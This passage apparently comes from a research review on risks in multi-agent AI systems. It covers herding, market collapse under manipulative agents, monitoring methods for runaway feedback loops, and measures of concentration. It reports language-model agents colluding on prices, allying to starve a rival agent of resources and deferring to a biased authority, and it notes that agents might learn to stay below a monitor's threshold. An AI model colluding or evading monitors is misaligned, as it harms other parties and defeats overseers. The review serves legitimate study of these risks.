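Doubling the average number of contacts lowered this threshold by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents follow social information more closely had no clear effect. To cut the feedback from the market, Zhang and colleagues showed agents prices from a parallel run without the manipulation. This barely changed the threshold, which went from 2.75% to 2.67% in a society of 1,000 agents. But when they stopped harmful messages from travelling beyond their first recipients, fewer than half of the runs collapsed at every share they tested. The collapse therefore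 depended mainly on messages spreading from agent to agent, and feedback through prices contributed little.

*WolfSociety* is weak evidence about language models, however, because they controlled at most 10 of its 2,000 agents. Simple rules ran the others. A version with no language models showed much the same pattern, with the threshold falling from 4.75% for 100 agents to 3% for 1,000. The paper's finding that conformity hardly matters is about a setting in the simple rules, so it doesn't contradict the herding that Hashemi and colleagues measured. Collapse also depended on the type of manipulation. When the harmful agents traded with themselves to fake activity, the society never collapsed, even when they made up 12% of it.

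### Prices, queues and handoffs in small groups

Small groups can also fail without any harmful members. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 kinds of scenario in which agents compete for resources, hand work to one another or decide together. The researchers usually repeated each condition only a few times, so their counts are better evidence that a failure can happen than of how often it happens.

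In a pricing game, three agents sold the same product, which cost each 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, the seller with the lowest price won, and the sellers could message one another. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient, long-term persona. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences. The experiment also didn't test whether a seller would lose by undercutting the others, which the researchers' formal definition of collusion requires.

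In another scenario, three agents shared a processor that was cheap for 20 hours, and each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one other agent to the front of the queue. The first agent used this power in four of six trials and never helped the agent next in line. When the move was free, the first and third agents tended to form an alliance that used up all the cheap hours and left the second agent with nothing finished. An $80 fee for the move made the alliance temporary. The alliance was not clearly harmful overall, because it completed two whole jobs. In plain queue order, each agent would have finished its first stage, but none could then have afforded the second.

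A single cue about seniority changed the outcome when agents handed work to one another. Five agents worked in sequence on a medical case. The second recommended the treatment that the guidelines supported. The third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one, and the last two checked the work and wrote the final plan. The final plan was right in all ten runs in which the prompts didn't mention seniority. It was wrong in all ten runs in which the prompts for the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced, even though those prompts also warned that authorities can be wrong.

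Conformity was harder to identify in group decisions. Ten agents assessed a false news story that had many views and authoritative-looking sources, and a summarising agent gave the verdict. It wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to pressure from the majority. But in four of those six runs, more agents had called the story fake than true, so the summariser was not simply following the majority. The story's apparent popularity may have influenced the verdict instead.

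A debate about a faulty phone is better evidence. The moderator usually switched to the majority's answer, whether or not it was correct. When it initially favoured the correct repair but faced seven analysts who preferred the wrong one and three engineers who preferred the right one, it chose the wrong repair in all four runs. With seven engineers and three analysts, a moderator that started with the wrong answer switched to the engineers' correct one in three of four runs.

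### Does herding fade as models improve?

Hashemi and colleagues' results suggest that a model's susceptibility to influence depends at least partly on its capability. Across their 13 models, divergence from independent choice tended to be lower in models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline similarly fell as scores rose. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people had, and Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people.

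These correlations don't isolate the effect of capability, because the stronger models also differ in size and training, and most of them reason before answering. Lower susceptibility also didn't guarantee self-correction. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than all 13 models, still chose papers about four times as often when the papers had an arbitrary head start.

Economic theory also gives a reason to expect some herding from very capable agents. In the classic model of an information cascade, which economists developed in 1992, agents take turns choosing between two options. Each agent sees the earlier choices and has a private hint that is right two times in three. If the first two agents choose A, the third should choose A even if its own hint favours B, because two hints outweigh one. Later agents can't infer the third agent's hint from its choice, so they all face the same decision it did.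 If agents follow their own hint whenever the evidence is tied, the group settles on the wrong option 20% of the time, even though every agent reasons correctly. With hints that are right nine times in ten, this falls to about 1%. Better judgement makes a wrong cascade less likely, but agents still follow one another, and a wrong cascade still doesn't correct itself.

The important factor is therefore how much an agent can find out for itself. According to Hashemi and colleagues' review of earlier work, Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 models and found that methods for making a model resist mistaken peers generally also made it less open to correct ones. On questions that a model could work out, reasoning helped it both resist mistaken peers and accept correct ones, but the trade-off remained on hard science questions and factual recall.

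Herding will therefore probably fade in tasks where agents can easily check the options, but it is likely to persist where checking is hard, such as when an agent has to choose among thousands of unfamiliar tools and can try only a few. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility to decline on simple tasks as models advance, but warn that it could rise if tasks become harder and agents face pressure or incentives to agree, neither of which their experiment included.

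### How far the results carry over to deployed agents

The feedback in the song experiment is partly realistic because online marketplaces often show download counts or put popular items first, and agents may use the same pages as people. The experiment isolates the effect of such displays, and ranking the songs by popularity increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models. The operator of a tool registry therefore has reason to think about how it orders its list.

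Other features of the simulations could make them too pessimistic. An agent that installs a popular tool soon finds out whether it works, and can then drop it or leave a bad rating. The song agents got no such feedback. Deployed agents also run on a mixture of models and serve principals who want different things, which may disrupt herding. On the other hand, the simulations could be too optimistic because the song agents couldn't argue with or pressure one another, and nobody was trying to manipulate them.

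The failure rates are unlikely to carry over to deployed agents. A sentence about a doctor's experience changed the error rate from zero to 100%, and outsiders usually can't see deployed agents' instructions. The results are more useful for identifying conditions that make failures more likely, such as rankings by popularity or messages that travel many steps.

The main measurement would also be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. Hashemi and colleagues could see the role of chance because they ran the same market eight times. A real market has only one history, so an observer who sees one tool dominate can't tell whether it is the best or just had a lucky start. A marketplace could make part of this comparison by hiding the counts from a random sample of visiting agents. Their choices would show what agents prefer when they can't see the counts, although they might still learn of the tool's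 popularity elsewhere.

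## Can a harmful loop be detected before it does damage?

A monitor with long, consistent records could sometimes detect a loop that strengthens gradually, but it would have little chance of anticipating one set off by a sudden shock or a software update. The evidence comes from financial markets, simulations and theory. Even in markets, where the records are excellent, researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about what the main statistic shows.

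### Estimating loop gain from event times

The most direct method estimates the loop gain from a list of times at which something happened, such as agents renting servers. It uses a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. Events arrive from outside at a rate *μ*, and every event temporarily makes further events more likely. The total rate at time *t* is

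*λ(t)* = *μ* + Σ *φ*(*t* − *tᵢ*),

where the sum runs over all earlier event times *tᵢ*. The function *φ*, known as the kernel, gives the extra rate that an event causes and how quickly this fades. The area under *φ* is the loop gain *g*, which finance papers call the branching ratio.

If the gain *g* is below 1 and the outside rate *μ* is constant, the average total rate is *μ*/(1 − *g*), and *g* is also the share of events triggered by earlier events. Suppose 2 rentals a minute come from outside and the gain is 0.8. The total then averages 10 a minute, and 8 of those are responses to other rentals. Counting rentals can't distinguish this from a case where all 10 come from outside, but looking at their timing can, because triggered rentals bunch together.

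To fit the model, an analyst picks a shape for the kernel, such as exponential decay, and searches for the outside rate, gain and decay time that make the observed event times most probable. The analyst then stretches and compresses time so that the fitted model predicts an average of one event per unit of time. If the model is right, events arrive independently on the new timescale.

The method needs accurate timestamps and preferably more than a hundred events per window. It works without identifying which agent did what, so a marketplace or a public payment ledger could supply enough data. On a ledger, though, an operator that pays itself in bursts would look like a market with a high gain.

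### The dispute over financial markets

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied this method to E-mini futures, the contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. They fitted an exponential kernel to 24 million changes in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices from January 1998 to August 2010, using windows of 10 to 30 minutes. The gain rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to 0.7 to 0.8 from 2007. By the formula for average totals, one outside event led to about 1.4 price changes at first and 3.3 to 5 later, counting the event itself. They attributed the rise in gain to the growth of algorithmic trading.

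They also compared two days in 2010 when share prices fell sharply, by similar amounts and on similar volume. The fall on 27 April followed a rating agency's downgrade of Greek debt, and the fall on 6 May was the flash crash. The estimated gain stayed in its normal range on 27 April, as one would expect if traders were mainly responding to news. On 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. By 2:30 p.m., about 15 minutes before the exchange paused trading, it was already above the 95th percentile of its usual readings, while the rate of trading was still similar to that on 27 April.

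This is the best evidence that an estimate of loop gain can give a useful warning, but it comes from a single crash, chosen after the event. Taking a reading every five minutes gives about 80 per trading day, and on an ordinary day about four of them would be above the 95th percentile.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the long-term rise in the gain. They fitted price changes in the same contract over two-month periods, using a kernel that fades slowly enough for one event to keep triggering others for days. They estimated a gain close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They then simulated markets in which the gain was always exactly 1 and only the speed of reaction changed from year to year. When they fitted an exponential kernel to 30-minute windows of this simulated data, the gain appeared to start below 1 and rise steadily, much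 as Filimonov and Sornette had reported. In the simulated 1998 market, many responses came after the window had closed, so the fit missed them. In later years, reactions were faster and more responses fell inside the window.

If Hardiman and colleagues are right, markets had always been close to instability and had only sped up. They reserved judgement on whether the method could warn of a flash crash.

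Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that fitting the model to long periods introduces a different error. Trading is busier at some times than others, and if the model's outside rate is constant, the busy stretches can only be attributed to traders reacting to one another. When Filimonov and Sornette mixed stretches of independent events that arrived at different rates, the fitted gain was close to 1, although the true gain was 0. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual pattern within a day, but that doesn't remove differences between days. Filimonov and Sornette also found that imprecise timestamps and a few unusually long gaps between events could distort the estimate.

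A simpler estimate that uses only hourly counts shows how large this error can be. In a Hawkes process with gain *g*, the variance of counts over long enough periods is 1/(1 − *g*)² times their mean. Suppose that requests to a server are independent, but arrive at 50 an hour half the time and 150 an hour the other half. The mean is 100 and the variance is 2,600, of which 100 comes from chance and 2,500 from the change in rate. The variance is 26 times the mean, so the estimated gain is 1 − 1/√26, or about 0.80, although the true gain is 0 because no request triggered another.

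The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) left open which estimate to trust. Later work has mostly favoured a gain below 1, though Sornette co-wrote much of it. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, warn that trends, shocks and shifts that a model doesn't account for can look like long memory. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that the length of the window has little effect on the estimate for either E-mini or euro–dollar trading. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), which applies the model to chat messages, also concludes that analysts must let the outside rate vary.

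An estimate near 1 might also have a more worrying cause. According to *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), if a record contains a brief runaway episode and the analyst assumes a constant gain, the fitted value comes out just below 1. The same estimate could therefore come from a market that is always close to instability, from independent events whose rate varies, or from a burst that did run away. More data may not settle which. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (2026) finds that in a nearly unstable system with slowly fading responses, an analyst can learn the rate of outside events but not how close the system is to instability.

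Both of the disputed errors would arise with AI agents. A faster model would raise the gain measured in short windows even if agents reacted to one another no more than before. Thousands of agents that start scheduled jobs on the hour would produce bunched events even if they didn't react to one another. A monitor could model the schedule and keep its methods fixed, but it would be unwise to treat the resulting number as a literal measure of how close the system is to disaster.

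### Slow recovery as a warning

Another method looks for **critical slowing down**, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which the system moves to a different state instead of returning to its old one. Let *x(t)* be how far some quantity, such as the length of a queue, is from its normal level. A simple model is

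*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + noise.

After *k* steps, a fraction *aᵏ* of a shock remains, so the shock halves every ln 2 / (−ln *a*) steps. Each step adds noise with variance *σ*², so the long-run variance *V* satisfies *V* = *a*²*V* + *σ*², which gives *V* = *σ*²/(1 − *a*²).

| *a* | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | Steps for a shock to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
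| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

If each round of reactions takes one step, *a* is the loop gain. *a* also equals the correlation between each value and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, so a monitor can estimate it from ordinary fluctuations without waiting for a large shock. This requires regular measurements of one quantity, taken in the same way for a long time.

Variance alone is a poor signal because it also rises when the outside noise gets stronger. Autocorrelation alone can also fail, because agents that act on old information may overshoot in alternating directions, which makes *a* negative. At *a* = −0.99, the variance is again about 50 times that of the noise, but the autocorrelation is strongly negative, so an alarm set to go off when it rises towards 1 would not be triggered.

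In *Human Values Matter* (April 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated communities of GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in shared factories, exchanged messages and gifts, and could attack one another. Each had to consume resources every day and dropped out when it had none left. In three of the four conditions, prompts told about half the agents to reject a particular value. The researchers estimated the gap between the community's stable size and the smaller size at which it tended to collapse, and compared this gap with the autocorrelation. The half-lives below come from applying the simple model to their autocorrelations.

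| Value that agents rejected | Gap above the collapse threshold (agents) | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied half-life of a shock (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

The communities rank in the order the theory predicts, with slower recovery in the more fragile ones. But the runs lasted at most 100 simulated days, about as long as some of the implied half-lives. The communities also started with between 3 and 33 agents, and a gradual drift from the starting size towards the stable size would by itself raise the autocorrelation.

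The differences in autocorrelation are also tiny. The researchers pooled many surviving runs to get 5,320 pairs of consecutive days for each condition. An estimate from a single 100-day record would have a standard error of roughly 0.017, about twice the difference between the baseline and the most fragile condition. The test shows that autocorrelation can help rank communities by fragility when they can be run many times. The researchers did not try to forecast a particular collapse.

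### Measuring dependence between agents

A monitor with records of individual agents can check whether they act together more than chance would produce. The simplest measure is the correlation between their actions. Comparing agents in pairs works badly because distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero takes about 40,000 observations of a pair. The correlation is much easier to detect in the sum of all the agents' actions. If the actions of *N* agents each have a variance of 1 and any two have a correlation *ρ*, the variance of their sum is *N*[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents with a correlation of 0.01, this is about 101 times the variance that independent agents would produce, so a few dozen observations would be enough to detect the correlation.

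Correlation doesn't show that agents are influencing one another, since they may all be reacting to the same news. **Transfer entropy** gets closer, by measuring how much agent A's past helps to predict agent B's next action once B's own past is known:

*T*(A→B) = *H*(B's next action | B's past) − *H*(B's next action | B's past and A's past).

Here *H* is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. The transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit if A makes random yes-or-no choices and B always copies A's last one, and zero if they act independently.

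Inferring influence from the timing of agents' actions requires a time-ordered record for each agent, and it can still mislead. If agent A checks a news feed every second and agent B checks it every minute, A will seem to lead B even if they have no contact. Testing every pair would also produce many false positives. Among 10,000 agents there are almost 100 million possible directed links, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would report about a million links that don't exist.

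Some coordination can't be detected by comparing agents two at a time. Suppose A and B choose 0 or 1 at random, and C chooses 1 only when they differ. Neither A's choice nor B's alone helps predict C's, but together they determine it. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses measures of this kind to examine when a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. The agents played a guessing game without communicating, with only minimal feedback on the group's result.

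Groups of agents with basic instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between agents. Adding an instruction to think about what the others might do led them to complement one another in pursuit of the goal. A high synergy score therefore isn't enough to show that agents are working together, let alone that they are doing harm. Such measures are also hard to scale, since even ten agents with two possible actions each have 1,024 joint states and more than a million possible pairs of consecutive joint states.

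### Reading a coming split from one snapshot

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, September 2026) proposes, on theoretical grounds, replacing a long record of a few quantities with a single snapshot of many agents. It models agents that gain by taking different roles. In each encounter, two agents each choose to go or defer. If only one goes, it earns 6 and the other earns 2. If both defer, they earn 3 each, and if both go, they lose 1 each.

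Each agent carries a record of its past roles, which its partners can read with some error. An agent that has often gone first is more likely to do so again, and its partners are more likely to defer, which strengthens the record. The gain of this loop depends on how long records last, how clearly agents can read them, how well they interpret them, and how strong the convention is. Differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1, but the population splits into lasting roles if it is above 1.

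Such a split could be useful, for example when some agents plan and others carry out the plans. It matters for monitoring because the group may gain abilities that its members lack, as in the patchwork AGI hypothesis. A platform could also cause the split just by improving how it matches agents, so tests of individual agents wouldn't reveal it.

To look for a coming split, the monitor would write each agent's record as a list of numbers and compute their covariance matrix, which describes how these numbers vary together across the population. The eigenvalues of the matrix give the population's spread along independent directions. If random noise alone would produce a spread *v₀*, then below the threshold a direction with gain *gₖ* has the spread

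*vₖ* = *v₀*/(1 − *gₖ*), so *gₖ* = 1 − *v₀*/*vₖ*.

A spread of twice the noise level implies a gain of 0.5, and a spread of ten times the noise level implies a gain of 0.9. The full set of eigenvalues would also show whether later splits are likely to happen one at a time or all at once.

Fast deployment can leave too little time to detect the warning sign, which is slower recovery from disturbances. Suppose records fade over about a day and the gain is 0.9, so the population takes about ten days to settle after a disturbance. If the gain rises by 0.001 a day, a monitor has about 100 days to detect the slowing. If it rises by 0.1 a day, the population reaches the threshold the next day, before anyone can measure the slowing. The snapshot method doesn't need a long record, but Puelma Touzel still lists a slow enough rollout among the method's conditions.

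The snapshot also requires a large sample. In one of the paper's examples, two populations look the same until the loop gain reaches 13 times its level at the first split. One population then splits along all its remaining directions at once, while the other doesn't do so until 104 times that level. Before the first split, the relevant eigenvalues differ by only 7%, and distinguishing a single pair would take several thousand agents.

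Even with enough agents, only a platform that has the records, or can reconstruct them, could make the measurement. It might also have to give up some efficiency. In one simulated case, spacing out the splits to make them easier to forecast reduced the gains from coordination by about 40%.

The proposal has not been tested on deployed agents, whose records may not behave like points in this model. It is also designed to detect agents becoming different from one another. Herding shifts the population's average instead, so the method would miss the kind of runaway popularity seen in the song experiment.

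### Keeping an independent baseline

Most of these methods struggle to distinguish agents that influence one another from agents that respond to the same thing. Hiding popularity counts and rankings in a random sample of marketplace visits, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish them. If agents choose a tool in 40% of ordinary visits but only 20% of visits where the counts and rankings are hidden, that information probably accounts for much of the tool's lead. With 1,000 visits in the sample, the standard error on the 20% would be about 1.3 percentage points. The comparison would be much less precise for obscure tools, since agents would choose a tool with a 0.1% share only about once in the sample.

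This baseline wouldn't be fully independent, because agents may know of a popular tool from other sources, such as their model's training. Popular tools may also have better documentation because they attracted more users. The comparison would therefore tend to underestimate the total effect of social influence. A stronger design would divide agents into several groups and show each agent only its own group's counts, like the parallel worlds in the song experiment.

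A marketplace could estimate loop gain by briefly boosting the rankings of a random selection of similar, already vetted tools. If the boost directly produced 1,000 extra installations and those tools ended up with 1,600 more than the others, then 1/(1 − *g*) = 1.6, which gives a gain of about 0.38. Because the marketplace chose the tools at random, news or quality wouldn't explain the difference. But if the boost drew users away from the other tools, the comparison would count part of the effect twice.

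Popularity can reflect quality, so agents in the baseline would lose some useful information. The marketplace should therefore still show them safety warnings. The approach also works in only a narrow range of settings. A marketplace can hide a download count, but an agent can't trade without seeing a price, or sensibly choose a server without knowing whether it is full. On the open internet, nobody could keep a random group of agents from seeing what the rest are doing.

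### Sudden shocks, short records and changing populations

Critical slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches its tipping point gradually. A cloud outage or a tampered tool can push a system past the threshold while its everyday fluctuations still look normal. An update that reaches every agent overnight can raise the loop gain, making earlier estimates of it irrelevant. Research in finance offers some hope of telling causes apart. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) finds that price jumps due to outside news behave differently from those that arise within the market, and cites earlier work in which most large jumps in single stocks happened without news. But recognising the type of jump is of limited help if the damage has already happened.

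After a shock, a monitor might still catch the loop while it is growing. If one action starts a loop with a gain of 1.1, the loop takes about 25 rounds on average to produce its first hundred actions. At one round per second, that is about 25 seconds, so only an automatic response would be fast enough.

Short records also cause errors. In the simple model of recovery, an estimate of *a* from 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.04 when the true value is 0.9, so 0.9 is hard to distinguish from 0.95. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) shows that when the effects of events fade slowly, estimating the gain from windows of a fixed length introduces a bias that collecting more windows doesn't remove.

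Records can also be too long, because the population of agents changes while the monitor collects them. Tool calls by ChatGPT users, for example, doubled about once a month between January and August 2026. A model that assumed a constant outside rate could easily attribute this growth to agents triggering one another. A monitor could follow a fixed group of agents, but their owners may change the underlying model, and the group would leave out new agents, which may be causing the harm.

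### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if crises are rare. Suppose that 1 time window in 1,000 precedes a crisis, and that a test detects 90% of those windows and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 100,000 windows, the result would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 windows before a crisis | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 other windows | 4,995 | 94,905 |

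Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are right. For half of all alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

The example overstates how often crises happen. With ten-minute windows running day and night, 1 window in 1,000 means about one crisis a week. If there were only one crisis a year, with one window before it, about 1 alarm in 2,900 would be correct.

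If two tests like the one above made independent errors, requiring both to agree would detect 81% of the crisis windows and wrongly flag 0.25% of the others, raising the share of correct alarms to about 24%. But a busy afternoon could raise the estimated gain, the variance and the correlation between agents all at once, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

The 90% detection rate is the hardest number to establish. Measuring it requires a record of many crises, which large agent ecosystems don't have. Researchers can simulate crises, but the detection rate may not carry over to deployed agents, which might also learn to stay below a known threshold. Looking back at famous failures is misleading too, because anyone who tries enough statistics and window lengths will find one that rose beforehand. A fairer test would fix the method and threshold in advance, apply them to live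 data, and count the alarms on all the days without a crisis.

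## How is concentration among agents measured, and what do the measurements show?

Economists' indices of concentration also work for agents, but the results depend heavily on what one counts and whether one groups it by agent, owner or model. Nobody has measured concentration across the whole agent ecosystem. The existing figures come from a social network for agents, a map of the companies that supply AI, and an experimental economy with 22 agents.

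### What to count, and by whom

Measuring concentration requires choosing a quantity and a set of holders. The quantity might be money, computing power, attention, reputation or capability. An agent that leads on one of these may not lead on another. For example, the agent with the most sales may not have the best reviews. An agent can also gain influence from its position in a network, such as when many others can reach one another only through it.

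Concentration can be measured among agents, their principals, the developers of the models they run on, or suppliers of services such as cloud computing, depending on the question. One principal can instruct all its agents to raise prices, so a monitor worried about market power should group agents by principal. A flaw in a model could affect every agent that runs on it, whoever owns them, so a monitor worried about common errors should group them by model.

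Measuring each of five quantities for each of four kinds of holder gives at least 20 possible measurements, and the same market can look concentrated by some and dispersed by others.

### Top shares, the HHI and the Gini coefficient

Suppose *n* holders have shares *p₁* to *pₙ*, which add up to 1. The **top-k share** is the sum of the *k* largest. It is easy to understand, but *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of *k* is arbitrary and can change the conclusion. The top-k share also doesn't depend on how the top holders divide their part. For example, the top-4 share is 80% whether four holders have 20% each or one has 77% and the next three have 1% each.

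The **Herfindahl-Hirschman index** (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ *pᵢ*².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the probability that two randomly chosen units, such as two dollars of sales, belong to the same holder. It is 1 if there is a single holder and 1/*n* if there are *n* equal ones. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the **effective number of holders**, the number of equal holders that would give the same index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 0.18, which is equivalent to having fewer than about 5.6 effective holders.

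The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality among the holders on a list. It is the average difference between two holders' shares, divided by twice the average share:

*G* = Σ |*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*| / (2*n*),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. Inequality and concentration are different things. Two equal holders have a Gini of 0, and so do a thousand equal holders. The HHI is 0.5 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

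The same change can also look large on one index and small on another. *Market-Bench* (2026) simulates a market in which language-model agents bid for stock, set prices and write slogans. In a typical run, inequality rose quickly, more agents dropped out and the top-4 share increased, yet the HHI stayed in the range that economists consider competitive. To illustrate, suppose 20 sellers each have 5% of a market, so the top-4 share is 20% and the HHI is 0.05. If four of them grow to 10% each and the other 16 shrink equally, the top-4 share doubles to 40%, but the HHI rises only to about 0.06.

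Shares also depend on the period they cover, so *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) defines the HHI over a moving time window. In the earlier insurance example, buyer agents all switch to whichever seller is cheapest. If ten sellers each win every customer for one hour in turn, the HHI is 1 in each hour but 0.1 over the full ten hours. The ten-hour figure would miss the instability, and a one-hour figure could be mistaken for evidence of a lasting monopoly.

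### Six agents counted three ways

Suppose six agents handle 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the sales in a market. The owner of the largest agent also owns two of the 10% agents, and every agent except one of the 10% agents runs on the same model.

| Grouped by | Shares (%) | Top-2 share | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40, 20, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60% | 0.24 | 4.2 | 0.30 |
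| Owner | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 80% | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| Model | 90, 10 | 100% | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

The sales are the same in every row. The HHI nearly doubles from the owner row to the model row, but the Gini stays at 0.40.

Combining two holders with shares *a* and *b* raises the HHI by 2*ab*. The HHI by agent is therefore a lower bound on the HHI by owner, which is useful when a monitor doesn't know who owns what. The bound can be very weak, though, because an owner with the whole market could lower the HHI by agent to 0.001 by dividing its sales equally among 1,000 agents.

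The Gini gives no such bound. If three holders have 50%, 25% and 25%, and the two smaller ones merge, the Gini falls from 0.17 to 0 while the HHI rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The Gini is also easy to inflate. Registering 94 idle agents in the six-agent market would raise it from 0.30 to 0.96 without changing any sales, while the HHI would stay at 0.24.

The HHI by model also helps to estimate how strongly agents act together. If pairs of agents on the same model have a correlation of *ρ* and other pairs have none, the average correlation in a large population is about *ρ* × HHI. For example, 10,000 agents spread evenly over five models have an HHI of 0.2. A correlation of 0.05 within each model would give an average of 0.01, the same as in the earlier example of 10,000 traders.

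Grouping agents by owner requires a definition of ownership, since a company that owns an agent may itself have a controlling shareholder. Abeltino and colleagues review a method that treats anyone whose share of the votes exceeds a fixed threshold as in control, and follows the chain upwards until it reaches someone whom nobody else controls. The HHI can depend on the threshold. Suppose two agents each have half of a market and belong to different companies, and one investor has 25% of the votes in both companies. The HHI is 1 with a threshold of 20%, because the agents count as having the same owner, but 0.5 with a threshold of 50%, because they count as having different owners.

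### Position in a network

None of these indices takes account of who deals with whom. Measures of **centrality** do, using a network of agents and the links between them:

- Degree centrality is an agent's number of links, or their total weight if some links carry more traffic than others.
- Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a link to a well-connected agent counts for more.
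- Closeness centrality is higher the fewer steps an agent needs to reach all the others.
- Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others.

An agent can have the lowest degree centrality in a network and also the highest betweenness centrality. This happens, for example, when two groups of five agents, each fully linked internally, are connected only by an eleventh agent that has one link to each group. The eleventh agent has two links, fewer than any other agent, but all 25 pairs of agents from different groups depend on it to reach each other.

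Betweenness can exaggerate this dependence. Abeltino and colleagues note that it considers only shortest paths, whereas real traffic may take longer ones. If the two groups were also connected by a slightly longer path, the eleventh agent's betweenness would stay the same even though they could reach each other without it.

### Moltbook's agents and owners

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, launched on 27 January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found a key in the website's code that gave anyone access to the entire database. The database listed only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a person with a simple program could have added millions.

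If every agent were equally active and every owner had the same number of agents, the effective number of holders would be 1.5 million when counting by agent and 17,000 when counting by owner. The real distribution was probably much less even. For example, if one owner had registered 500,000 of the agents and the other owners had split the rest equally, the effective number of owners would be about nine.

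Reid and colleagues treat the Moltbook figures as some evidence of fabricated identities. In a Sybil attack, one party uses such identities to pose as many, for example to praise itself in a reputation system. Owning 88 agents isn't deceptive in itself, but a monitor would be wrong to count them as 88 independent participants.

Even the number of owners is uncertain. A person has to claim each agent through an account on the social network X, the only public link from the agent to a person. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found such an account for 97% of the 181,946 agents in its data. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts, of which 31% had no followers and about 7% had names that fit a pattern typical of automated registration. Some people may therefore have used several accounts.

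Agents with similar names may also have the same owner. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that 31% of 22,020 early agents shared a base name with at least two others. The largest group was 167 agents named "coalition_node" plus a number. But another group was named "Gpt", which many unrelated people might choose.

Outsiders also can't tell how much an agent does by itself. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), Moltbook doesn't verify whether an agent is autonomous or directed by a person. Wiz found that people could post while pretending to be agents.

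Activity on the site was unequal. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) collected about half of the posts from the first 12 days, covering 46,872 agents. About 39% of them had posted at most once and 7% had posted more than 20 times, which gave a Gini of 0.74. The figure depends on who is on the list. Adding the rest of the 1.5 million registered agents as accounts with no posts would raise it to about 0.99. (This is only an illustration, since some of those agents wrote posts that the dataset missed.)

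Attention was even more concentrated. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. This figure can't show whether the same few agents wrote most of the popular posts. Early vote counts are also weak evidence because the exposed key allowed anyone to change the database.

### The companies behind the agents

The most detailed measurement of concentration in AI covers organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 companies and institutes that provide AI models. For each one, the researchers ran Google searches for partnerships, investments and other deals in every month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract who dealt with whom, how and when from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they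 removed those that appeared fewer than three times and applied other filters.

In a random sample of 50 relationships checked against the original documents, 45 were correct in every field checked, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration using only established relationships between companies. They calculated a company's share as its fraction of all these relationships, counting each pair and type of relationship once per month.

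| Relationships | Companies | Gini | Share of top 10% | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
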